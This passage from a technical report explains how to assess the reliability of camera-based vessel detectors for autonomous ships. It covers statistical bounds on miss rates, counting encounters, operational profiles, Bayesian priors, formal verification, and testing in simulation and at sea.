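By filling the gaps between detections, a tracker could lift detector A from 94.7% to nearly 100% of frames on the boats it does see, raising overall recall to about 95%. It can't help with the 50 boats the detector never finds. Feeding the network several successive frames could help more, since it might pick up a faint object that can't be detected in any single frame. Liu and colleagues describe such methods in their review of restricted visibility. WaSR-T, for example, uses earlier frames to tell obstacles from reflections, which change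 from moment to moment. Another method uses motion over time to separate warm targets from waves in thermal video. They also report that 14 general-purpose trackers did worse on maritime footage, and that retraining on such footage helped. The review does not give the number of missed boats recovered.

Its account of radar and cameras is similar. Most of the studies it covers are about either the alignment of the two sensors, which drifts as the ship pitches and vibrates, or short-range millimetre-wave radar for small craft, which doesn't reach far enough for a merchant ship.

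The gain from radar depends on which boats the camera misses. If radar reliably tracks 80% of the 50 boats detector A misses, ten remain untracked, or 1% of the total. If the missed boats are mostly low wooden or fibreglass hulls, radar might track only 40% of them, leaving 30. A tracking rate that is a fair guess for boats in general could therefore be too high for the boats the camera misses. Measuring the gain requires recordings with both sensors running and an independent count of the boats.

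In the buoy contest, teams received each buoy's charted distance and bearing along with the picture. The organisers' baseline, which had the same information, found 29% of the buoys. The two best teams used the chart and the ship's motion to calculate where each buoy should appear in the picture, and found 69% and 76%. The winner also switched to a stronger detector. The runner-up kept the organisers' basic design and added a small network that predicts each buoy's position in the picture, so its gain probably comes mostly from the geometric calculation. This method helps only with buoys that are on the chart and in their charted positions.

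In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, Ahmed and Frémont (2026) added distance data from stereo cameras to the drone images used to detect floating containers. Average precision over ten thresholds rose from 95.2% to 97.0%. But the test was a simulation with five containers, and recall was already 100% without the distance data, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

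The best evidence is for larger pretrained models, which first learn from very large general image collections and then train on a modest number of maritime images. On LaRS, the 2026 winner combined one such network, DINOv3, with a standard segmentation method and reached 37.7% panoptic quality on movable obstacles, compared with 22.3% for the organisers' baseline. The winner also beat the specialised PanSR at night, in heavy reflections, in rain and in fog, though PanSR stayed ahead overall because it finds more small obstacles.

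Pretraining does not guarantee a high score. Two of the three teams in the day-and-night contest used pretrained networks from the SAM family. One won with 35.4% at night, and the other got 7.4%. The organisers credit the winner's explicit modelling of poor visibility. On the small onboard computer, the 2026 winner used a DINOv3-trained network and scored slightly below the previous year's winner, which had a much older design.

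### Figures to ask for

These results suggest what a developer should report beside the mAP. The assessor can ask for all of it on the same test run, at the confidence threshold and tracker settings that the ship will use:

- recall by distance, or by the object's width in pixels after any shrinking of the picture
- false alerts per hour, measured on video that includes empty sea
- the share of encounters in which the system reported the object by the required distance, with the number of encounters and of different vessels
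- the share of frames in which the detector found each vessel, and pictures of the vessels it found least often
- separate results for stopped vessels and for each weather, light and sea-state band in the ODD, counted against the boats known to be present
- the result on a ship and an area that supplied no training images
- the speed and input size on the computer that will go on board, after any compression of the network
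- how many versions the developer tried on this test set, and whether any of them trained on its images

These measures don't require a new benchmark. Developers can calculate most of them from two files, one listing every detection with its time, position and confidence, and the other listing every vessel with an identity and a distance. A developer who has only the mAP has probably never matched the detections to the vessels.

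## How much testing shows that a detector is reliable

Once the developer has matched detections to vessels, an assessor can count encounters and misses. These counts are stronger evidence when there are more encounters, when the encounters are independent of each other, and when they closely resemble those the ship will have in service.

### What a clean record proves

If a system misses a share *p* of encounters, and misses are independent of one another, its chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that misses 1 encounter in 1,000 has a 37% chance of no misses in 1,000 encounters, and that chance falls below 5% only after 2,995. A tester who sees no misses in 2,995 encounters can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

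The general formula, for a confidence level *C*, is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a detector misses nothing in *n* encounters, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters without a miss.

The 95% confidence level means that a network with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 693 encounters without a miss at 50% confidence and 4,603 at 99%, so a claimed miss rate means little without its confidence level.

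A test that allows no misses also rejects many good networks. The table shows what happens when the tester allows some.

| Misses allowed | Encounters to show 1 in 1,000 | Encounters to show 1 in 4,000 | Chance that a network twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 11,982 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 19,000 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | about 42,000 | 57% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | about 77,800 | 82% |

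The tester has to set the number of encounters and allowed misses before the trial starts. Suppose the plan is 2,995 encounters with no misses, but the network misses once and the tester extends the trial to 4,742 encounters, the number required when one miss is allowed. A network that misses 1 in 1,000 can then pass with either no misses in 2,995 encounters or one in 4,742, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

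In the earlier example with an alert officer, the tolerable miss rate was 1 in 4,000, and the ship would hit 200 small craft a year if neither vessel acted. A trial with no misses would then take 60 ship-years, or six years with ten ships. With nobody on the bridge, the tolerable rate was 1 in 40,000, and the trial would take about 600 ship-years. Boats that would have passed clear can also count, which shortens the trial, but they may be easier to detect, because a boat on a collision course stays on nearly the same bearing and hardly moves against the background.

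### Why a minute of video is about one trial

A camera that films a boat for a minute at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 images, but these are not independent trials. The hull, the light and the sea barely change in a minute, so if the network detects the boat in one frame it will probably detect it in the next. A tester who treated the images as independent could claim a miss rate below 1 in 600 after testing the network on only one boat.

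Statisticians correct for this with the correlation *ρ* between results from the same group, which here is the frames of one boat. A group of *m* frames is worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent frames. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,800 frames are worth two. Even if it is only 0.1, they are worth ten. Detector A from the previous section, which never saw one boat in twenty, has a *ρ* of about 0.47. Its 300 frames per boat are worth about two, so its test on 300,000 frames carries as much information about recall as some 2,100 independent frames would.

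Filming at a higher frame rate or for longer adds almost nothing. Another boat, on another day, adds a trial.

### How to count encounters

Encounters can be dependent as well, and the person counting has some freedom to flatter the result. A few rules, written down before the trial, remove most of that freedom:

- An encounter starts when radar, a GPS logger or a person reviewing the recording shows that the object was there to detect, and not when the system first reports it.
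- If the system reports an object in time but then drops it for longer than a stated time, the encounter still counts as a miss.
- The network, the confidence threshold and the tracker settings stay the same throughout.
- The tester decides whether to exclude an encounter, for example because the recorder failed, without knowing whether the system detected the object.
- The log gives the vessel, date, place and weather for every encounter, so that anyone can group them later.

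The last rule matters because a ferry route may produce 3,000 encounters with only 300 different vessels. If the network's misses are random, a record with no misses shows a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If the network misses particular vessels every time, as detector A does, the record contains only 300 trials and shows that the network misses fewer than 1 vessel in 100. Real misses usually fall between these two patterns, so a report should give both figures. Twenty boats from one fishing fleet on one hazy morning raise the same problem, because whatever hides one of them probably hides the others.

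### Weighting by the conditions the ship will meet

The bound also assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of the encounters in service. Software engineers call the probabilities of the situations a system will meet its operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why the profile matters, using the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs in that ratio.

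The same calculation works for a ship. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Share on route A | Share on route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 80% | 60% |
| Clear night | 500 | 5 | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| Haze | 500 | 20 | 4% | 5% | 20% |

The raw miss rate is 27 in 3,000, or 0.9%. Weighting by the shares gives 0.43% on route A and 1.06% on route B. The same test might therefore support approval on route A but not on route B.

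The share of encounters in each condition will always be uncertain. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs in a complex environment, so every measured failure rate only approximates the real one. An assessor can still calculate how much the uncertainty matters. If haze made up 10% of encounters on route A instead of 5%, with clear days reduced to match, the miss rate would rise from 0.43% to 0.63%.

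Wiesbrock's method for building a profile would improve the earlier coverage table, which treated the conditions as independent. The modeller specifies the overall share of each condition and a few functions that describe how one depends on another, such as how the number of pleasure craft falls in strong wind. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. The modeller should keep dividing conditions until the system's failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. In the ship example, "haze" probably needs dividing further, since a white hull and a dark one disappear at different distances. Wiesbrock says a uniform failure rate within each condition is hardly achievable in practice, but that even rough profiles were much better in his experiments than giving every combination equal weight.

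A profile also shows which failures are worth looking for. Many researchers test networks by searching for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of this effort probably goes into inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use, and so may do little to improve reliability.

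### Proof by distance travelled

Testers can avoid estimating a profile by sailing ships with the system and counting what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive in an equivalent trial. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

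Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. It requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a trial needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. "Driving to Safety" concludes that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommends supplementing it with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

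*Driving to Safety* finds that test driving can demonstrate reliability for common failures. Showing that reported crashes are no more frequent than with human drivers (190 per 100 million miles) takes 1.6 million miles without such a crash, which the paper's test fleet could drive in about a month. Driving in service also exposes the system to the real mix of conditions and tests all of it, including the people who supervise it. The argument against relying on driving applies to rare events, which include collisions between ships and small craft.

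In the earlier example, perception was allowed to cause one collision in 2,000 ship-years. Demonstrating that from collisions alone would take about 6,000 ship-years without a collision. Counting missed encounters instead reduces this to 60 ship-years, entirely because of the two one-in-ten assumptions about the officer and the boat. The trial doesn't test those assumptions, so they need support from other evidence.

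Distance is a worse measure of testing at sea than on the road. A ship can meet very few small boats while crossing an ocean, then pass dozens in an hour off a fishing port, so a vendor who advertises a million nautical miles of experience has not said how many encounters that included.

### Testing the hard cases more often

If misses happen mainly in haze, recording thousands of boats in sunshine seems wasteful. Importance sampling tests hard conditions more often than they occur in service and corrects for this by weighting the results. If boats in haze are ten times as common in the test as in service, each miss in haze counts as a tenth of a miss.

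Testing difficult conditions more often than they occur at sea helps most when the aim is to estimate a miss rate and the test produces some misses. Suppose 1% of encounters are in haze, and the system misses 1 in 50 of those and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Estimating the overall miss rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 321,000 randomly chosen encounters. If 12% of the test encounters are in haze, it takes about 137,000.

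Testing some conditions more often than they occur in service does not reduce the number of tests needed when the detector misses nothing. The lowest upper bound the tester can then claim for the overall miss rate is the largest value of 3*w*/*n* across the conditions, where *w* is a condition's share of encounters in service and *n* is its number of tests. A random sample of 12,000 encounters would contain about 120 in haze, and a record with no misses would show an overall miss rate below 1 in 4,000. If the tester instead used 1,200 encounters in haze and 10,800 in clear weather, the overall bound would rise slightly, to about 1 in 3,600, but the bound for haze alone would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%. That is worthwhile for an owner who limits the risk in the worst condition.

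To reduce the total number of encounters, the tester has to assume something about the easy cases. If the system misses boats in clear weather no more than a tenth as often as in haze, about 1,300 encounters in haze without a miss would show an overall miss rate of no more than 1 in 4,000. But the detectors that relied on wakes were worse at finding stopped boats, and a boat can be stopped in perfect weather. The tester has to know which cases are hard for the network, and they may differ from the cases that are hard for a person.

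*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a method that chooses test cases using signs in the network's behaviour that a misclassification is likely, and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. On a ship, the tester could label more of the recordings in which radar and camera disagree, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Every recording must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for boats that the sample could never include. A very small chance can make the estimate unstable. If the tester labels one in 50 of the recordings in which radar and camera agree, a single miss found there counts as 50.

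### Adding what was known before the trial

The 3/*n* bound ignores anything known about the network before the first encounter. A December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. Its writer and colleagues had reworked the problem to ask how much driving adds to prior confidence in a vehicle, since nobody would put one on the road without some.

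Bayesian methods do this calculation. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible miss rate before the trial, multiplies it by the chance of the observed result at that rate, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Here is an example with only three possible rates, after 300 encounters without a miss:

| Miss rate | Probability before | Chance of 300 clean encounters | Probability after |
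|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 97% | 89.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 74% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 5% | 1.3% |

The trial almost rules out the worst rate but hardly affects the middle one. The probability that the system is worse than 1 in 4,000 falls from 30% to 11%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 1,100 encounters without a failure, less than a tenth of the 11,982 that the basic bound requires.

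The saving depends on the starting probabilities in the second column. If the assessor had started with 35% on the middle rate and 45% on the best, the same conclusion would take about 3,000 encounters. The example also leaves out rates such as 1 in 3,000, which fails the requirement but could not be distinguished from a pass with 1,100 encounters. A fuller list of rates would reduce the saving. The mailing-list message makes the same point about cars, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

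Prior probabilities can come from simulation, an earlier version of the network or trials on a sister ship, but each source has to be relevant to this network on this ship. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, doubt that such prior knowledge is easy to get for neural networks. An assessor who accepts a Bayesian claim should also ask for the result under a pessimistic prior.

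### The probability of misclassification per random input

Zhao and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled image by also testing the network on slight variations of it. They measure the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), which is the chance that the network mislabels the next input drawn from the operational profile. The method has four steps.

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. A cell must be so small that everything in it has the same true label. The researchers choose the size from the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
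2. Estimate how probable each cell is in use. A smoothing method called kernel density estimation turns the collected examples into a continuous probability distribution.
3. Estimate how often the network is wrong within each cell, by feeding it random inputs from that cell and comparing its answers with the true label.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the products: pmi = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability of cell *i* and λᵢ the error rate in it.

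Their first test used points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. In the version by Dong and colleagues, the pmi came out at 0.49%, although the network got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. They take the difference as a sign that the network is robust, but it may also come from how the method labels cells. Many cells contain no collected example, so the method gives them the label that the network itself chooses most often there. A network that is consistently wrong throughout such a cell therefore scores almost perfectly in it. The researchers acknowledge that this labelling is a strong assumption where a network has regions of very poor performance. A wooden boat unlike any in the data would fall in such a cell, and if a ship's network classified it as water, the method would count that as correct.

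The upper limit that Dong and colleagues published, 0.490% at 97.5% confidence, is only just above the estimate and also needs checking. Their formula gives this limit if 0.000004, which they label as the variance, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit is about 0.88%.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells in this way. Dong and colleagues simulated an underwater inspection vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a wave tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. Each camera image contained 196,608 numbers. They trained a second network to compress every image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested the detector on variations of a random sample of images. They also listed ways the mission could go wrong, such as passing too close to an asset, and drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces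 each accident back to component failures. The tree shows how small the pmi has to be for a given accident rate. They set no target because they found no good statistics on how often human divers and remote operators make mistakes.

Researchers trained the detector once normally and once on images altered to mislead it. Training on the altered images reduced its average precision on test images from 91.7% to 85.4%, but its probability of misclassification per input (pmi) also fell, because the detector coped better with small changes. The same training cut the average precision of a real ground robot's sign detector from 98.8% to 80.1%, and in that case the researchers concluded that the training could reduce reliability. Benchmark scores alone would therefore not show a buyer which of two versions of a network is more reliable.

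The method has further limitations for a ship's lookout. It covers only classifying objects, and Dong and colleagues leave location, the timing of detection and tracking to future work. It treats successive inputs as independent, so a pmi of 1 in 10,000 per image can't be read as a miss rate per encounter. It also assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile, which the researchers say may not hold, since developers usually balance their training data. Compression to eight numbers kept the main features of nearby objects but blurred the background, so a boat six pixels wide would probably disappear.

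### Obstacle detection on freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives a complete calculation from image errors to accident risk for a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. The train's detector must not miss an obstacle more than once in 10 million hours. The calculation needs an estimate of how often the neural network misclassifies an obstacle, and the paper proposes a new way to obtain one.

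One approach groups images by how the network classifies them. When the network classifies an image as an obstacle, the pixels can be changed gradually without changing that output. All the images that can be reached in this way form one class. The network has many such classes, and it does not report an obstacle whose image belongs to none of them.

The tester draws random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. With 100 equally common classes, this takes 519 images on average. The tester then supposes that there is one more kind of obstacle that the network cannot see, and that each draw has a small probability *p* of including it. From *p*, the tester calculates how many draws are needed to include that kind at least once with a chosen confidence. If the network misses no obstacle in that many draws, the tester concludes with that confidence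 that no such kind exists. If too many obstacles fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again. Reusing the same database after every retraining would gradually weaken the test.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose this because counting misses takes too many images when errors are rare. But the number of draws cannot fall below the basic bound. The tester still needs 29,956 images for a 95% chance of including a kind of obstacle that makes up 1 in 10,000. The method adds evidence that the test exercised every class the network uses. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues extend the test with an upper confidence limit on the error. They argue that looking inside the network is essential to show that the tests covered it, and they hope to transfer the method to aircraft that taxi,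 take off and land automatically.

The second part of the calculation combines several detectors. A module has two channels, one using a neural network and one using conventional image processing, and it reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and their errors are independent, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. Three different modules together miss 0.0016³, or about four obstacles in a billion. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, that gives one unreported obstacle in about 3 billion hours, far better than the requirement. For a single module, Gleirscher and colleagues print a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, although their own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake doesn't affect the result for three modules, and a single module fails the requirement at either rate.

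The result depends on the channels failing independently. If all six fail together on just one obstacle in 1,000, the system fails about 800 times as often as allowed. To meet the requirement, such shared failures must affect fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000, and showing this directly would require testing on 2.5 million obstacles. The researchers propose to check independence by finding which pixels each of two channels relied on and testing statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. This could reveal channels that work in the same way, but it could not rule out shared failures where the image gives neither channel anything to rely on, such as a grey hull on a grey sea.

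The train study excludes fog by assuming that the cameras detect when the picture is unusable and the train then brakes to a stop. A large ship needs far longer to stop, and a stopped ship in a traffic lane is still a hazard. The study's model also covers only situations with an obstacle or a degraded picture, so it leaves out false alarms, which add up across the six channels because any one channel can stop the train. On a ship's bridge, the acceptable rate of false alarms would limit how many channels the designer could combine in this way.

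### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof about every input in a stated set. The proof usually shows that the network's output stays the same if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a stated amount.

Suppose a network takes only two pixels as input, calculates the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, and reports a boat when the score is 0.5 or more. A picture with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.3 scores 0.7. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the network reports a boat for all of the infinitely many pictures in that range. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the score can drop to 0.4, so the network misses the boat in some of those pictures.

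Real networks repeat such steps through many layers. A verifier can calculate the highest and lowest value at each layer, but the ranges grow wider than they should because they include combinations of values that cannot occur together. The final range may include both "boat" and "water" even if no input in the set changes the answer. The verifier then returns "unverified", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample. Exact methods avoid this but take far longer as the network grows.

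Dong and colleagues ran the verifier AI2 on their image classifiers, using the same cells as in the reliability model, and AI2 returned "unverified". One classifier, for handwritten digits, has about 200,000 weights, and another, for small colour photographs, has 15 million. In 2017 the verifier Reluplex could give exact answers for networks of about 300 neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. By the mid-2020s, tools that calculate ranges layer by layer could prove some properties of image networks with millions of weights, mostly for small pictures and very small changes. Common ship detectors have around ten million weights or more and process pictures of 640 by 640 pixels or larger. A vendor who claims a proof at that size in 2026 should state the network, the permitted change per pixel, and the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeded.

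Larger proofs would still reveal little about fog. Suppose a hull has a brightness of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the haze has a brightness of 0.8. If half the light gets through, the haze formula given earlier puts the hull's brightness at 0.55, a change of 64 steps on the usual 255-step scale. A typical proof might cover changes of up to two steps. For a boat three miles away, that limit includes only air so clear that visibility exceeds 500 miles.

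A verifier can use the haze formula to try to prove that the network reports the boat for every amount of haze up to some limit. This result would be more useful, but it would apply only to haze that follows the formula, and real fog is patchy and leaves drops on the lens.

There is no formula for proving that a detector will recognise an unfamiliar hull. A robustness proof starts from an existing picture and covers only pictures that look almost identical to it, so a proof for a white fibreglass boat does not cover a wooden one. Robustness also does not imply correctness, as Zhao and colleagues show with a classifier that answers "dog" to everything and is perfectly robust. A ship's detector that never reports anything would pass every such proof, so testers still have to try detectors on wooden boats.

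## Testing in simulation and at sea

An assessor can count encounters from recordings, a simulator or a ship at sea. Developers usually begin with recordings, which cost least, and finish with voyages on which the ship depends on the system. When they find a fault at sea, they go back to the recordings. No sequence of tests has become standard. Lloyd's Register, a classification society, has a six-stage method built around the ODD and the operational envelope, according to maritimes.gr's *UK-Korea workshop sharpens focus on regulatory readiness for autonomous shipping* (2025).

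### Six kinds of test

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Whether a new version misses boats that the old one found | What would have happened after the system's own alert or turn |
| Simulation | How perception errors affect the ship's manoeuvres, even in encounters too dangerous to stage | Failures that depend on details the simulator leaves out |
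| Hardware in the loop (the onboard computer receives simulated signals) | Delays, lost frames, faulty connections between devices | Effects of salt, vibration and ship motion on the cameras |
| Running silently beside the crew | Misses and false alerts in the real mix of traffic and weather | How officers respond to alerts |
| Staged encounters | The distance at which the system first reports a known boat | How often it misses boats unlike that one |
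| Supervised operation (the ship uses the output) | How the system and the crew work together | What would have happened if the crew had not stepped in |

A replay is useful only if the recording contains what the network would receive on board. Uncompressed colour video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 25 frames a second takes about 1,240 megabits a second. Storing it at the 10 megabits a second assumed earlier requires 124-fold compression, which tends to discard faint detail, such as a boat two pixels wide. To measure the loss, the tester can run the network live for a few hours, run it again on the recording, and compare the detections.

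If the new software would have turned the ship at three miles, a recording still shows the old course, but a simulator can follow the turn. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (2025), Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues at the classification society DNV used a simulator to find out how accurate perception has to be. They gave collision-avoidance software the position, course and speed of another ship, with random errors added, and ran each situation 1,000 times for each size of error. In a crossing, the ships' average closest distance fell from 358 metres with perfect information to about 330 metres once the position errors had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more. In a head-on encounter, it fell from 374 to about 365 metres, and only with errors above 15 metres. The ship also changed course more often, which makes her movements harder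 for other ships to predict.

An owner could use this method to find the largest perception error at which the ship still passes at a safe distance. The published numbers only illustrate the method, because the researchers assumed the errors instead of measuring them on real sensors, and simulated open, calm water. Errors of 8 or 15 metres are also much smaller than the half-mile errors a single camera can make when estimating distance.

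Hardware-in-the-loop tests are good at finding timing faults. If the onboard computer stamps each camera image half a second late while the ship turns at one degree a second, the system places every object half a degree off its true bearing. That error is about 15 pixels in the 1,920-pixel camera, or nearly 50 metres at three miles, which is enough to match a radar echo to the wrong vessel. The same software would pass on a developer's desktop computer, where the images arrive in perfect order.

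In silent running, often called shadow mode, the officer keeps the usual lookout without seeing the system's output. The officer's actions still affect the count. If the officer turns away from a boat at four miles, the boat may never come within three miles, the distance by which the system had to report it. Leaving out all such encounters removes many of the boats that were easy to spot and makes the system look worse than it is. Keeping only the ones the system reported makes it look better than it is. The tester has to choose a rule for these encounters before the trial and apply it to every boat.

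Once officers can see the system's output, the trial results also depend on how the officers use it. DNV's *SIMAROS* describes such a demonstration on the Norwegian ferry Bastø 6, where a system combined camera, radar and AIS data and showed the output to the navigators. DNV gives no results from the demonstration.

A sea trial does not necessarily test perception. *Sim2Sea* (2026) trained a navigation program in simulation and then let it steer a real vessel. The obstacles and coastlines existed only on the simulator's map, data on real traffic came from AIS, and the camera images went to a safety operator. This is a reasonable way to test steering, but it provides no evidence about detecting a boat without a transponder.

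Tests with real targets reveal other faults. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a small uncrewed craft that uses a camera to find and collect floating bottles. In the field, it missed bottles mostly at long range, in low contrast or when sun glare saturated the camera, and the farthest of its 805 detections was about 14 metres away. Errors in converting image positions into positions on the water could make the craft switch briefly to another bottle and leave its path. On a ship, similar errors might cause an unnecessary turn.

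### What 250 scenarios prove

The bound from the previous section can be used to roughly check a staged trial if the number of scenarios is published. MarineLink reports that Anschütz validated more than 250 collision scenarios for its automatic collision-avoidance system in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord. The company said target detection and the system's other functions all performed excellently.

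If the 250 scenarios were independent encounters and the system missed nothing, the trial shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3 in 250, or 1.2%. That limit is about 48 times the 1 in 4,000 that the earlier example allowed with an alert officer on the bridge. A single miss would raise the limit to 1.9%. If the same ten boats served as targets throughout, and the network tends to miss particular boats every time, a trial with no misses shows only that the network misses fewer than about one boat in four.

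MarineLink doesn't report the number of misses or the number of different boats. The trial may well have met Anschütz's goals, which included gathering user feedback, and 250 scenarios are enough to expose common faults.

### Learning from supervised voyages

Supervised operation exposes ships to ordinary traffic, which staged encounters lack. In Japan's Meguri 2040 programme, five consortia ran autonomous voyages on commercial routes with seafarers supervising on board, and the ships automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats. In a 2023 white paper that drew on this experience, ClassNK concluded that the problem "you won't know until you use it" will inevitably remain, and proposed a shared database of the defects and near misses that crews find in service.

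Whenever the crew takes over, the tester needs to know whether the system would have acted in time. The tester can load the encounter into a simulator, remove the officer's action and let the software continue, but the result is only reliable if the simulator is accurate. Crews may also come to rely on the system during a long trial, so data from later voyages may reflect a less attentive lookout than data from earlier ones.

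### The gap between simulated and real images

The DNV simulator passes a list of ships to the software and produces no images. To test the network itself, a simulator has to use models of hulls, waves, light and air to calculate what the camera would record. The six-metre boat is less than two pixels wide at three miles, so its appearance depends mostly on how the renderer blends boat and water within a pixel. Renderers usually blend them so that the picture looks right to a person. A different setting could make the boat brighter or fainter and change the distance at which the network detects it.

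*A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) describes a way to measure such a gap in automated driving. The method compares simulated sensor data directly with real data, then compares how well a program that uses the data performs on each. The paper applies it to three kinds of radar model, using multi-object tracking software as the program. Both comparisons are necessary, because a simulated image can look convincing and still be too easy for the network, or look crude and still give the right detection distance.

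For a ship's camera, the tester could film a boat carrying a GPS logger, then rebuild the encounter in the simulator with the same distances, light and waves. Suppose a tester does this for 100 encounters, and the network misses ten boats at sea and ten in the simulator. The overall miss rates agree, but if only one boat was missed in both, the simulator predicts which boats the network will miss no better than chance, since 10% of 10% of 100 is one. Its results might still serve as a rough average. If eight of the ten match, the simulator is reproducing most of the causes of the misses.

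Better detection after training on simulated scenes doesn't show that a network that passes a test in the simulator would pass it at sea, though such results are often taken as evidence that a simulator is realistic. In *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), researchers trained a detector for laser-scanner data on simulated scenes and then on real ones. Compared with training on real data alone, this raised average precision at an overlap of 0.5 from 7.4% to 38.1% with a tenth of the real training data, and from 55.1% to 76.6% with all of it. These large gains show that simulated scenes can teach a network useful shapes.

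Test procedures for shipping have concentrated on whether the simulated ship moves correctly. *Development of recommendations for digital testing of MASS navigation safety* (Chua, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) proposes three stages of digital testing before sea trials in Singapore. The tester first compares the simulated ship's motion with benchmark data, then checks that the software can steer the ship between two points in wind and waves, and finally tests collision detection and avoidance. An equivalent first stage for sensor images would measure the difference between simulated and real images before testing the network. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (WMG, University of Warwick, 2023) calls for a qualification process for virtual test environments in land, air and marine transport, so that authorities can trust the evidence they produce.

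### Judging thousands of simulated runs

A simulator can run far more encounters than anyone can watch. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe how DNV's researchers automate the testing. One program sets the vessels' positions, courses and speeds, and the simulator runs the encounter. A second program, the test oracle, determines whether the system passed. A search program then uses these results to generate more encounters like those that went badly.

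The oracle needs criteria that a computer can measure. COLREG calls for action in "ample time" and with "good seamanship", terms its drafters deliberately left flexible. Researchers have translated some of the rules into formal logic or penalty scores, but Vasanthan and colleagues still consider it hard to turn these terms into clear criteria.

Perception is easier to judge automatically than a manoeuvre, because the simulator's files contain the position of every vessel. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), for example, automatically labels its images with a bounding box around each vessel and the distance to it. An oracle only has to check that the system reported a vessel by the required time and kept reporting it.

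The search program seeks out encounters likely to cause failures, so its failure rate is not a valid miss rate. For example, 400 failures in 5,000 runs does not imply that the system would miss 8% of the time in operation. To estimate the miss rate, the tester has to run a separate set of encounters drawn at random from the operational profile.

Vasanthan and colleagues want a human tester to set up and monitor the process, examine the overall results, and check individual runs. Checking a random sample can put a limit on the oracle's error rate. If the oracle passes 10,000 runs and the tester finds no error in 299 of them, chosen at random, then fewer than 1% of the passes are wrong, with 95% confidence. Almost 100 misses could still go unnoticed, whereas a system that misses 1 encounter in 4,000 would produce only two or three in 10,000 runs. The oracle therefore has to be far more reliable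 than a spot check can prove. A simple criterion, such as the time of the first report, helps because an inspector can read the few lines of code that apply it.

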